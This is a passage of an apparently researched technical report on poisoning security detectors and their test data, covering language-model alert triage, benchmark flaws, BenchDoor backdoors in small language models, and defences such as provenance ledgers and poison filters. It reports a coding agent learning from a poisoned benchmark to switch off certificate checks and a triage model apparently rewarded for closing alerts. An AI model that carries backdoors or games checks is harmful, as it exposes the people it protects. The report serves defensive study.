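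Canale had told the models to treat every field as untrusted data. That helps against a planted instruction, because a model can recognise an instruction and ignore it. But a false explanation is just untrue data, like a wrong label in a training set, and the model can discover that it is false only from a source the attacker can't write to, such as the company's own record of approved work. Background facts of this kind mattered even without deliberate deception. When Canale removed the tables that linked people, devices and services, the share of attacks that still reached analysts through flash-lite fell from 30% to 21%.

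### Limiting what the model may close

Canale concludes that a language model shouldn't make the final decision on every alert. In the system he recommends, the detectors give each alert a risk score between 0 and 1. Alerts with a score of 0.9 or more, and a few rare and severe signals, go straight to analysts. The model may close the others only if its confidence is at least 0.9.

In three simulated two-day periods, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts regardless of the model's answers. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but each of those attacks had raised another alert that stayed open. On three new periods, which Canale generated after fixing the design, the model lost four attacks. A company with fewer overlapping detectors would have fewer other alerts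 to reveal an attack when the model wrongly closed one. The simulation also recorded every system perfectly, which real companies can't do.

The confidence rule also depends on accurate training data. Canale fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model, small enough for a company to run on its own machines, on 1,208 simulated alerts. Every answer in the training examples stated a confidence of 0.9, however clear or doubtful the case was. Nobody had tampered with the examples, but these confidence values were false, and the model learned to state 0.9 every time. The rule therefore could not use confidence to separate clear cases from doubtful ones. One version of the model missed 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict. A version trained with two passes through the examples missed none, but it let through 10.2 false alarms a day.

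Canale also trained the small model by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good answers. Closing a false alarm earned 1 point and sending it to an analyst earned nothing. Closing an attack cost 1 point and sending it to an analyst earned 0.5. If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, the model expects to earn (1 − p) − p by closing it and 0.5p by sending it on. Closing pays better when:

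1 − 2p > 0.5p, or p < 0.4

Under this scheme, a model that estimated a 35% chance of an attack would do best to close the alert. Before the reinforcement learning, the small model wrongly closed 36% of alerts from attack types missing from its training data. Afterwards, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them across six runs. Canale suspects that the model learned the incentive, but could not confirm this because a model that always states the same confidence doesn't reveal its actual probability estimate.

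## Why can a poisoned detector pass its tests?

Before releasing a retrained detector, a team usually compares its test scores with those of the version in use. Many of the poisoned detectors described so far would have passed that comparison. The damage can be too small to show in an average score, the test data may already be wrong, and sometimes the attacker has supplied part of it.

### Sixty errors among 48,214 files

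Suppose a detector classifies 97% of a test set of 48,214 files correctly, and poisoning then makes it misjudge 60 more. Its accuracy falls by 0.12 percentage points, to 96.88%. Its accuracy on two clean test sets of this size could easily differ that much by chance.

Even this small drop appears only if all 60 files are in the test set. In the Bi-Iocane attack, for example, the researchers picked the 60 targets, and a team would have no particular reason to test on them. If none of them is in the test set, accuracy doesn't change at all. An attacker often wants to protect malware that nobody else has seen yet, which no test set can contain. The test set will also lack files that carry a backdoor's trigger.

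The same arithmetic applies to any group of inputs. If a group makes up a share w of the test set, and accuracy within it changes by Δ, then overall accuracy changes by:

w × Δ

If a malware family makes up 0.1% of the test set, a detector could go from catching 95% of it to catching none, and overall accuracy would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points.

A June 2026 experiment in *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in trained models. It tested whether benchmark scores would expose an outside provider that tampered with the training of a model for a paying company. The dishonest provider ran the agreed 10,000 training steps. For each of ten chosen inputs, it also pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer during 100 of those steps.

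The image classifier and the language model each gave the wrong answer on all ten inputs. The image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.14% to 93.06%, a loss of eight images in 10,000. The language model's accuracy at predicting the next piece of text rose by 0.024 points. The largest change was in the share of texts that the language model predicted without error, which fell by half a point to 4%.

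This provider interfered with the training calculations, not the data, so the experiment is evidence about tests rather than about data poisoning. The targets may also have been easy to change. In a related experiment, Su and colleagues chose inputs on which the model had nearly given the other answer, and it would be harder to change a detector's answer on malware it recognises with confidence. They propose repeating parts of the training and comparing the adjustments at each step. That wouldn't expose poisoned data, because an honest repeat would use the same agreed data and be poisoned in the same way.

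### Testing each malware family separately

One answer to the averaging problem is to score each group by itself. Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, proposed a simple version. The team picks a few files at random from every malware family and records the share S that the current detector catches in each. After every retraining it measures the new share S′ on the same files, and it investigates a family if:

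S − S′ > D

Here D is the largest drop that the team will accept. The check set stays small because there are far fewer families than files.

The check works well against an attack on a whole family. With 1% of the training data poisoned, a boosted-tree detector's average detection rate for the targeted family fell from 95% to 47%. With 20 check files per family, the detector would catch about 9 instead of 19, which is an obvious drop. The method reportedly detected up to 99.23% of such attacks.

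In the next experiment, the attacker tried to hide single files, using 100 from each of 234 families. The attacker planted a trigger in harmless training files and later put the same trigger into the one malicious file to be hidden. The family check failed against this attack because none of the check files carried the trigger, so the poisoned detector still caught them. It would probably even catch the target file without the trigger.

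Some attacks need no trigger, and the tests can catch one only if the target file is among the check files. If a family has 1,000 known files and the team checks 20, the chance that the target is included is 2%. Even then, a single miss among 20 files lowers S′ by only 5 points, so D would have to be less than 5 points to flag it. With 20 files for each of 234 families, the check set holds 4,680 files. If retraining turned just 1% of those into misses for ordinary reasons, the team would have about 47 misses to investigate after every release. New families are also a gap because the team has no earlier score to compare with.

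The study is weaker evidence that such attacks need little poisoned data or go unnoticed. Hiding a file completely from the boosted trees required poisoning an average of 8.7% of the training data, or about 52,000 files. Overall accuracy was 97.87% for the clean detector, 97.85% when poisoning had cut the target's detection rate to 50%, and 97.12% when that rate reached zero. The drop to 97.12% means about 1,500 more misclassified files in a test set of 200,000, which a careful team might well question. Bi-Iocane later needed only about a hundred near-copies per target, so the limits of family testing matter more now than the 2020 attack suggested.

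### A benchmark with errors in a quarter of its records

Test data often contain errors even when no attacker has tampered with them. CIC-IDS2017 is one of the most widely used datasets for testing network intrusion detectors. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded it over five days on a test network with simulated users and 14 classes of attack, and published it as about 2.8 million flows. For years, researchers mostly took a high score on it as a sign that the data were sound.

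Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen went back to the raw packets in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021) and found errors at several stages. The first was in the program that grouped packets into flows. In TCP, each side of a connection sends a FIN packet when it has no more data to send, and the connection ends only after both have done so. But the program closed the flow at the first FIN. The few packets that followed became a second, meaningless flow with the same label as the original connection. These extra flows made up 25.9% of the dataset and about half of some attack classes.

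The labels also had problems. The dataset's creators labelled every flow between the attacking and attacked machines during an attack as part of it, whatever the flow contained. Two out of three attempts by infected machines to reach the botnet's controller failed to connect, but these were still labelled as botnet traffic. Most of the flows in two classes of web attack carried no data from the attacker. One denial-of-service tool was supposed to hold connections open but sent the server requests to close them, so the attack didn't work.

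Engelen and colleagues repaired the program and rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the records. They applied the label "Attempted" to attack connections that carried no data and counted these as harmless in their test. Then they trained and tested a random forest on the old and new versions of the data.

| Class | Flows, original | Recall | F1 | Flows, corrected | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
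| Botnet | 1,956 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 738 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 151 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 27 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| SQL injection | 21 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 159,023 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Overall accuracy was 0.99 both times. Botnet flows were only 0.07% of the original dataset, so missing more than half of them lowered accuracy by about 0.04 percentage points. The results for cross-site scripting and SQL injection come from only a handful of test flows, so they are weak evidence.

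The botnet result also needs careful interpretation. On the original data, the random forest had learned to look for packets that reset a failed connection, so it was recognising failed connections rather than botnets. Correcting the labels removed that confusion, but it also made the task easier because the hardest flows no longer counted as attacks. Engelen and colleagues argue that a detector which judges each flow by itself can't distinguish a botnet's failed connection from any other. The corrected labels are therefore a reasonable way to test such a detector, but a security team would still want to know that one of its machines keeps trying to contact a botnet. A test that counts those attempts as harmless doesn't measure whether they would be detected.

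Other groups found more errors. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* (2022) reports misordered packets, duplicated packets and unlabelled attacks. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, found mistakes in how the attacks were run, documented and labelled in this dataset and its 2018 successor, and rebuilt the data completely. Rosay, Cheval and colleagues, in *Network Intrusion Detection*, found miscalculated features and wrongly identified protocols, and wrote their own program to extract the flows again. A score reported "on CIC-IDS2017" may therefore come from any of several datasets.

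### Tests that are too easy

Correct labels don't help much if the attacks in a test set are all alike. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) examined seven popular intrusion datasets and more than 65 kinds of attack. It found doubtful design choices in every dataset, including features that reveal the label and millions of nearly identical flows.

In the CIC-IDS2017 dataset, every denial-of-service attack requested the same web page. As a result, 97% of the attack flows had a response size of about 11,595 bytes, and no harmless flow did. A published neural network used 100 features to detect these attacks with 99.7% accuracy. Flood and colleagues got the same accuracy from a random forest with three features. In another dataset, UNSW-NB15, the protocol and a counter that limits how far a packet can travel are enough to separate attacks from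 harmless traffic with 98% accuracy, though neither feature is related to how the attacks work.

A detector can score nearly perfectly on data like these by learning only one quirk of the test network. Poisoning could ruin most of the other things it has learned without lowering its score.

The way a team divides its data can make the test easier still. Many datasets come without a fixed division into training and test sets, as Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, note in their survey of 89 of them, so each user makes one, often at random. If a record has c identical copies and a random quarter of the data goes into the test set, the chance that a copy in the test set has at least one twin in the training set is:

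1 − 0.25^(c − 1)

The chance that a test record has a copy in the training data is 75% if the dataset contains two copies, 94% if it contains three and 99.6% if it contains five. The detector can classify these records correctly from memory. If 20% of test attacks have a copy in the training data, and the detector catches all of those but only 80% of the rest, measured recall will be 84%.

Removing exact duplicates isn't enough, because flows from one attack session closely resemble each other and a random split puts some in the training set and some in the test set. Information also leaks through data preparation. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026) lists scaling features across the whole dataset as a common fault. If a team divides each feature by its maximum over the whole dataset, the training data contains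 information about the test set. The review concludes that performance falls substantially when researchers split the data by time or test on another network.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, November 2026) shows how much of this remains after the labels have been repaired. Zaro took the version of CIC-IDS2017 rebuilt by Liu and colleagues and removed another 384,774 flows, or 18% of the usable ones. All were exact duplicates except 28, which had the same features as a flow with a different label. Zaro then trained four detectors, set each one's threshold for a false positive rate of 1%, and tested them in three ways. The third test left a whole family of attacks out of the training data, and the table gives the average over six families.

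| Detector | Known attacks caught, random split | Known attacks caught, later traffic | False positive rate, later traffic | Unseen families caught, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.5% | 1.6% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.8% | 1.4% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 96.2% | 1.6% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | not run | not run | 22.8% |

Testing on later traffic made little difference to the tree-based detectors' detection rates, but this was still an easy test because the later traffic came from the same recordings, often from the same attack session. False alarms rose more noticeably. On a network with a million harmless flows a day, the random forest would raise 16,000 false alarms instead of the 10,000 the team had planned for.

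The results in the last column are much worse, though nobody had poisoned these detectors. A clean transformer that misses three-quarters of a new attack family looks exactly like one poisoned to miss it. Chance makes the two even harder to tell apart. Five runs of the random forest, none trained on port scans, differed only in their random choices, but two caught 81% to 85% of the scans and the other three caught only 23% to 26%.

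Testing with slightly altered versions of known attacks would not have revealed the problem, because the transformer caught at least 94.6% of those that stayed within realistic limits. A score averaged over all possible thresholds would also have hidden it. XGBoost scored 0.949 out of 1 on unseen port scans by that measure, but caught only 10% of them at its 1% threshold.

Random splits are most dangerous when the feed is poisoned, because they put poison into the test set as well. Suppose a feed contains 100 near-copies of a malicious file, all falsely labelled harmless, and the team sets aside a random quarter of its data for testing. About 25 copies end up in the test set with their false labels. The test then favours the poisoned detector, which calls these copies harmless and is marked correct. A clean detector flags them, and its 25 detections are counted as false alarms. If the test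 set has 25,000 files labelled harmless, those 25 alone produce a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is as much as many teams allow in total.

### Benchmarks that reward the wrong lesson

The false labels in that example got into the test by accident, but an attacker can also put them there on purpose. Someone did this in 2013 with two crafted files that turned up in AV-Test's test set.

Wu, Hong and colleagues observe in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026) that developers choose training data partly by how much it raises benchmark scores. An attacker could therefore offer data that raises the score and plants a backdoor. The attack succeeds if the score goes up and the backdoor works on triggered inputs that the developer never sees.

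The researchers trained two small language models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on three tasks: answering multiple-choice questions, judging the sentiment of tweets, and answering harmless questions that sound risky. The attacker poisoned between 2% and 10% of the examples in the dataset they controlled, depending on the task. The researchers tested each model on each task under five arrangements of who supplied what, making 30 combinations. In all 30, the benchmark score rose, and the attack success rate was between 82% and 100%.

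| What the attacker supplied | What the developer trained on | Gain in benchmark score, points | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data only | That training data | 2 to 37 | 92–100% |
| Test data only | The test data itself | 19 to 53 | 87–100% |
| Test data only | New examples that a language model wrote from the test data | 19 to 43 | 94–100% |
| Test data only | The same, minus examples too similar to the test | 17 to 42 | 90–100% |
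| Training and test data | The training data | 15 to 47 | 82–100% |

The first row is the most worrying for a security team because the benchmark was clean and the developer did nothing improper. The model really did improve, because at least 90% of the supplied examples were good and taught it the task. For two of the three tasks, Wu and colleagues compared the trained model with one that had no extra training, so the gain measures the effect of the whole dataset. The poisoned examples may not have contributed to that gain.

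In the last row, by contrast, the attacker put the same artificial cue into the training and test sets, so a model that had learned the cue scored at least 99% on two of the tasks. Keeping the two sets strictly apart did not help, because the same supplier had made both.

Rewriting the test data almost always removed triggers made of rare words or invisible characters, but triggers that were part of the meaning or the answer format survived in more than 99% of examples. The attack was much weaker with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and its success rate there was at most 30%. The researchers ran each combination only once, so the exact percentages could change if the tests were repeated.

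In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (September 2026), Roesner and Kohno tested poisoned benchmarks on coding agents that improve themselves. Such an agent solves a set of programming tasks, reviews its results, changes its own instructions or tools but not its language model, and starts again.

In the most successful benchmark, the task was to write programs that fetch web pages securely. Such a program normally checks a server's certificate to make sure nobody is impersonating the server. Every test server had an untrusted certificate, so a program passed only if it skipped the check. One agent, Hyperagents, wrote itself instructions to turn the check off. It then frequently left the check out of programs for ordinary websites, where nothing in the task called for skipping it.

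The attack worked on two of the three agents in largely their published form. On the third, the Darwin Gödel Machine, it worked only after the researchers rewrote one of the agent's internal prompts, which a real attacker could not do. The original prompt seems to have protected the agent by telling it to make general improvements and avoid fixes for particular tasks. Of the first five kinds of flaw the researchers tried to teach, only the certificate flaw showed much promise, though two others later worked at least partly. Agents that picked up the flaw often kept it after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

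Neither study tested a security detector, so their success rates don't directly show how well the attacks would work against malware or intrusion detection. The closest security equivalent to Wu's experiment is fine-tuning a triage model on someone else's labelled alerts. The first arrangement in the table also seems plausible for a malware detector, because Severi's backdoors worked with 1% of the training data poisoned and a new feed usually improves detection. Those backdoors also worked without the false labels that BenchDoor needed. A better score is therefore a reason to adopt a feed only if the team has also checked where the feed came from.

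The loop in Roesner and Kohno also applies to some security systems, which adjust their own prompts, rules or thresholds to do better on a set of past cases. If that set contains real attacks labelled "benign", the system can get a perfect score only by learning to close them. Even an ordinary detector has a simple form of this loop, since false labels in the validation data can raise its threshold.

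### Building a trusted hold-out

A trusted hold-out is test data that a team keeps out of training and labels independently of the training feed. Its labels should come from different people and rest on different evidence. If VirusTotal supplies the verdicts for both sets, an attacker who fools its engines corrupts both in the same way, and the poisoned detector agrees with the false test labels. To get independent evidence, a team can run suspicious files in an isolated environment, use the findings of past incident investigations, or stage attacks on its own network and log every action. Such a log is better evidence than the addresses and times used to label CIC-IDS2017, because it shows whether each connection did anything.

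Some records will remain doubtful. Goldschmidt and Chudá note that even experts can struggle to label network traffic, and that an infected machine also sends plenty of harmless traffic. It is better to mark such cases as uncertain, or as attempted attacks, and score them separately than to label each one "malicious" or "harmless".

The hold-out data should be newer than everything in the training set, because the detector will face newer data in use. Each attack session or malware campaign should fall entirely on one side of the dividing date, and the team should calculate any scaling from the training data alone. However, newer records have less reliable labels because antivirus engines and analysts have had less time to correct their mistakes. EMBER2024's 30-day wait for harmless files allows for this. A team can also set the newest data aside at once but wait a month or more before settling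 the labels. Keeping some data from before a new feed was connected is useful too, because a file that the detector used to catch and now misses is worth investigating.

The team should inspect records that also occur in the training data, then remove them. Zaro discarded the 28 flows with contradictory labels, which is reasonable in a study of a fixed dataset. In a live feed, however, Bi-Iocane would leave files that are almost identical to hold-out files but have the opposite label.

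Whoever manages the training data should not be able to read or change the hold-out. Ideally, a different group keeps it under separate accounts and returns only scores. That group should not upload the files to a public scanning service, which would pass them on to subscribers and perhaps back into the team's own training feed. The hold-out must also come from a different supplier than the training data, because two of the five BenchDoor arrangements need no access to the test data beyond the scores. The hold-out becomes less independent each time the team adjusts a detector in response to a hold-out score, so the team should use the validation set for routine tuning and the hold-out only to decide whether to release.

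Each version of the hold-out needs a fixed record of its files, a cryptographic hash of each file (a short code that changes if the file does), and the source and date of every label. Liu and colleagues recommend publishing the rules that produced the labels too. They had to reconstruct these rules for CIC-IDS2017 because its creators had not released them. Their published scripts, *CNS2022 Code*, cover the corrected labelling and the experiments that measured how the labelling errors alone affected classifiers, so others can repeat that measurement. When a security team corrects its labels, it should score both the old and the new detector on the corrected set. Otherwise it can't tell whether a better result comes from the detector or from the labels.

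Labels also go out of date, since a file that looked harmless in spring may turn out to be malware by autumn. Before each release, an analyst can take a random sample from the hold-out and label it afresh without seeing the old labels. If 5 of 500 turn out to be wrong, the error rate in the whole set is probably between 0.3% and 2.3%. Even a rate in that range can be too high. If 1% of the files labelled harmless are really malicious, a perfect detector will flag them all and appear to have a false positive rate of 1%. A team that requires a rate of 0.1% or less would reject the perfect detector or raise its threshold until it missed those files.

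Analysts have to recheck some of the records that the detector apparently got right, as well as those where its output differs from the label. Most accidental labeling errors turn up where the two differ, but a false label that matches a poisoned detector's output does not. If analysts rechecked only the disagreements, they would miss these false labels, and each round of corrections would move the hold-out labels closer to the detector's outputs.

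## Can poisoned records be found before training?

A trusted hold-out set can show that a retrained detector has got worse, but it rarely shows which of several million training records caused the decline. Keeping bad records out takes less work than finding them afterward, and the first controls to put in place need no statistics.

### Who supplied each record, and who changed it

The fullest official advice is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in May 2025 with CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency), the FBI, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends a provenance ledger, a cryptographically signed list of changes. People can add entries to the ledger but can't remove any without detection. The supplier signs the original data, and anyone who revises a record signs the revision. Before each training run, the team checks the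 database's certificate. If the check fails, the team cancels the run and audits the data.

Hashes and signatures stop some cheap attacks. Large public datasets are often lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired domain on a list can replace the files there. According to the guidance, buying enough domains for an effective attack costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and $60 in some. If the list's maker recorded a hash of each file, the download script can discard any file that no longer matches.

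But a signature shows only that a record hasn't changed since somebody signed it, not that the record was true. The crafted files that reached Microsoft in 2013 would have passed any such check, because Microsoft received exactly what the sender had made. Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2025), published follow-up guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025. New Zealand's edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, warns that hashes and signatures can't reveal changes made before the data was published. It recommends testing outside data on an isolated system before moving it to any internal store.

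Similarly, write permissions can stop an intruder or a careless employee from editing stored labels, but they can't stop a stranger from uploading new files to a public feed. For those files, the ledger is most useful after poison has been found. If a team learns that one supplier sent poisoned files, it can use the ledger to list all of that supplier's files and retrain without them.

A limit on near-duplicates would have made several of the earlier attacks harder. Yang and colleagues, whose Bi-Iocane attack relied on up to 100 near-copies of each target, suggest capping the number of such copies or their total weight in training. They propose finding the copies with fuzzy hashes, which are similar for similar files. In the earlier log-loss example, counting a hundred false copies as one record would lower the detector's score for the file from 0.99 to 0.5, below a threshold of 0.8.

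The cap is less effective if the training set has no correct record of the file to offset the one false copy that remains. A team should therefore also send any group of near-duplicates with contradictory labels to an analyst. Neither rule catches clean-label backdoors, whose poisoned files may have little in common apart from the trigger.

Two other suggestions from the NSA and its partners need more caution. One is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison, which they say works if there are few poisoned examples. But Souly and colleagues found that the effect of poisoning depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on the amount of clean text around them. The other is to treat abrupt changes in a model's performance as a sign of attack and gradual ones as ordinary drift. But the attack that raised traffic on the backbone network by 5% a week would have looked like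 drift.

### Screening the records themselves

A team can also score each record for suspicion and remove those with the highest scores. Every scoring method assumes something about how poisoned records differ from genuine ones.

The most direct one, reject on negative impact, measures what a record does to the detector. The team trains one model on data C that it already accepts and another on C plus the new record r, then tests both on a trusted validation set. If E is the error on that set, the impact of the record is:

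E(C ∪ {r}) − E(C)

The team rejects the record if the impact exceeds a chosen limit. Testing millions of records individually would take millions of training runs, so a team would have to test them in batches. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, DUTI, which searches for the records that most influence the model's error on a small trusted set.

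Both methods share the weakness of average test scores described earlier. A record aimed at one file barely changes the error on the trusted set, and may not change it at all if the set doesn't include that file.

Deep kNN, the check of each label against its nearest neighbours that Lan and colleagues tried against AndroVenom, assumes that most of a poisoned record's neighbours are genuine. If an attacker plants c near-copies with the same false label, they all pass a check of k neighbours when:

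c − 1 > k / 2

One check removes a record if most of its nearest neighbours have a different label. If the check uses 11 neighbours, seven copies of a false record are enough to defeat it, because each copy has the other six among its neighbours. With 250 neighbours, even a hundred copies are outnumbered by the genuine records around them. But the check can't distinguish a small group of false records from a small group of unusual true ones. If 40 files from a new malware family resemble harmless software, a check with 250 neighbours removes all 40.

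For the next three methods, the team first trains a throwaway model on the suspect data, then trains the real one after cleaning. Activation clustering requires the throwaway model to be a neural network. The team runs each training record through the network and saves its activations, the numbers in the last layer before the verdict. An algorithm then splits the records in each class into two groups by their activations, and the team discards the smaller group. This should work because the network relies on the trigger to classify a poisoned record, so the activations should differ from those of genuine records with the same label. But in security data, the "harmless" class includes games, installers and printer drivers, and the smaller group may be one of these instead of poisoned records.

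Clustering can work very well on other data. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) reports a filter for recordings of spoken commands that removed over 98% of the poison in most tests and never more than 8% of the clean data. Even that may leave too much poison, since a few dozen poisoned recordings were enough to make the attack success rate jump in the paper's experiments. In one set of tests, removing 99% of the poison left 54 recordings, which implies about 5,400 to begin with, so a 98% filter would leave about 108.

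Spectral signatures use activations too. Within each class, the team finds the direction v in which the activations vary most, which is the same calculation as in the PCA traffic detector. If h is a record's list of activations and h̄ is the class average, the record's score is:

((h − h̄) · v)²

The team removes the highest scorers and retrains. This works only if the poison is what makes the activations vary most in that direction. Suppose the clean activations have a variance of 1 along the line between the clean and poisoned records, and the poison is a share ε of the class at an average distance d. The poison then adds this much variance:

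ε(1 − ε)d²

With d = 10, a 5% share of poison adds 4.75, which would probably stand out, but a 0.1% share adds only 0.1. Ordinary variety among harmless programs could easily exceed that, and the method would then discard unusual genuine records instead. A later version called SPECTRE uses estimates of the average and spread that a few extreme records can't distort much, then rescales the data to make poison stand out more.

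Loss filtering removes the records that the throwaway model gets most wrong. One version, TRIM, repeatedly trains on the subset of records with the least error. Loss filtering assumes that poisoned records are hard to learn. A false label on an ordinary file may well be, but a hundred consistent copies or a clear trigger are easy to learn, so the filter can miss them. It can also remove a genuine record of a rare attack, because such a record can have a large error.

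TRIM also has to be told how much data to remove, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues criticise most of the defences they review for assuming that the defender knows the poisoning ratio. If a team guesses a ratio of 5% for a million records when only 0.1% are poisoned, it discards at least 49,000 good ones. The researchers' experiments used models that predict a quantity instead of a class, and some defences left these models worse than no defence did.

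### How the methods compare

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, ran several of these methods on the same 50,000 small photographs. For the backdoor tests, they poisoned 1% of the images but kept the labels correct. The table shows attack success rates.

| Backdoor | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 89% | 90% | 27% |
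| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 94% | 56% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 94% | 76% | 34% |

Activation clustering nearly eliminated one backdoor, Narcissus, and had almost no effect on the other three. A team that had tested it only on that attack would have greatly overestimated it. Another method, FLARE, cut the success rate of all four attacks to 10% or less, but it discarded so much data that the model's accuracy fell from about 95% to between 46% and 55%.

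SAGE, a method from Han and colleagues, starts from 22 images that an expert has checked: two clean images from each of ten classes and two confirmed poisoned ones. It compares every other image with these 22, gives more weight to the checked images that are most similar, and removes the image if at least half of the weight falls on the poisoned pair. Against three attacks that used no trigger, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average and discarded at most 2% of the training set. In one of those tests, SAGE and a rival method, EPIC, both held the attack to a 5% success rate, but EPIC discarded 20,174 images while SAGE discarded 897.

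Deep kNN found far less of the poison in these tests, on average between 19 and 219 of the 500 images. Yet one attack that had succeeded in every trial always failed once about 176 of its poisoned images were removed. How much poison a filter has to catch depends on how much the attack needs to succeed, so the share caught is a poor measure of protection by itself.

SAGE is designed to work from a few confirmed poisoned records, which a security team will have if it has already uncovered part of an attack. But nobody has shown that it works on malware or traffic, and its checked examples must be correct. Han and colleagues cite an earlier study in which one poisoned image in a trusted set of 100 made a detection method do worse than guessing. In the same study, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had altered features and correct labels.

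Results on malware data depend just as much on the attack. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) tried a standard filter for unusual records. It caught anywhere from none to all of the poison, depending on the kind of poison.

### A filter built for security data

Boosted trees have no hidden layers, so activation clustering and spectral signatures don't apply to them directly. Earlier attempts to run these methods on the raw features of malware were ineffective, according to Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*. Their own filter targets the clean-label backdoors that Severi had earlier planted in malware and traffic detectors. It works with any type of model and needs no trusted data:

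1. A decision tree ranks the features by how much they help to separate malicious from harmless records. The filter keeps the top 4 of about 1,100 traffic features, or the top 16 of about 2,300 malware features, because an effective trigger has to use features that matter.
2. A clustering algorithm groups the records labelled harmless that are close together in those few features. Poisoned records share a trigger, so they should end up in the same small groups.
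3. The filter assumes that the largest group is clean. It trains a model on that group and all the malicious records, then measures the model's error on every other group.
4. It adds the groups with the lowest error, 5% of the groups at a time, and retrains after each addition. It stops when 80% of the groups are in.
5. It discards the remaining groups, or "patches" them by replacing their most important features with values from accepted records.

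| Data | Poisoning ratio | Attack success, no defence | After discarding | After patching | False positive rate after discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 0.1% | 50.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.21% |
| Botnet traffic | 0.5% | 85.8% | 6.5% | 11.0% | 0.04% |
| Botnet traffic | 1% | 88.5% | 0.2% | 9.8% | 0.04% |
| Botnet traffic | 5% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 0.02% |
| Malware | 0.5% | 24.5% | 6.2% | 25.7% | 2.03% |
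| Malware | 1% | 34.3% | 7.0% | 25.1% | 2.08% |
| Malware | 2% | 59.4% | 21.0% | 68.2% | 2.13% |
| Malware | 4% | 98.7% | 6.2% | not reported | 2.05% |

These figures are for boosted trees. Discarding the suspicious groups worked well on both kinds of data and gave better results than most of those on photographs. A second rule, which chose groups by how sharply the error on them dropped once they joined the training data, cut the 21.0% to 6.4%. Patching was a reasonable compromise for traffic but no use for malware, where it sometimes made the attack more successful.

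The main drawbacks of discarding suspect data are more false alarms and lost detection. Discarding produces about 4,000 to 5,000 more false alarms per million harmless files than patching, which kept the malware detector's false positive rate at about 1.65%. On traffic data, the F1 score after discarding varied between 86% and 97%. The malware tests used only a tenth of EMBER's training files and averaged two runs per attack, so small differences in the table mean little.

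The filter discards a fifth of the groups even when nobody has poisoned the data, although the largest group alone usually holds at least half of the records. It also accepts everything labelled malicious without checking, so the harmless apps that AndroVenom mislabels as malicious would go into training. Severi and colleagues expect that an attacker who knew about the filter could make the poison less likely to cluster, but that this would probably weaken the backdoor.

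### A poisoned malware feed

In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) simulated a company that retrains its malware detector on an incoming feed. They altered working malware to various degrees, added it to the feed with the label "harmless", and retrained a boosted-tree detector. When they repeated the test with correct labels, performance stayed stable, so the false labels caused the decline in performance.

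| Poison in the feed | Poisoning ratio | Recall | False positive rate | Area under the curve | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 94.7% | 3.20% | 0.9922 | 0.597 |
| Lightest alterations | 2.85% | 86.0% | 0.92% | 0.9918 | 0.794 |
| Heaviest alterations | 6.73% | 93.1% | 2.00% | 0.9922 | 0.700 |

The lightest alterations lowered recall by far the most, even though they used less than half as much poison as the heaviest. Recall stayed between 93.0% and 93.5% with the three intermediate versions.

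Much of the fall in recall, from 94.7% to 86.0%, came from a much higher threshold rather than from damage to what the detector had learned. The area under the curve, which is the chance that the detector scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one, hardly moved, so the poisoned detector ranked files almost as well as before. False positives fell by more than two-thirds, which is consistent with a higher threshold.

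The researchers set the threshold to aim for a false positive rate of 0.5%. If the data used to set it included lightly altered malware labelled harmless, the poison may have raised the threshold, as described earlier. Heavily altered malware looks less like malware, so it would have raised the threshold less.

A team that set its threshold on trusted harmless files could probably recover much of the lost recall. The study doesn't show how much, because it doesn't compare the two detectors at the same false positive rate, and the area under the curve is a weak guide to performance at rates of 1% or 0.1%. Even the clean detector's false positive rate on the hold-out was six times its 0.5% target. The experiment was also small, with 12,500 files in total.

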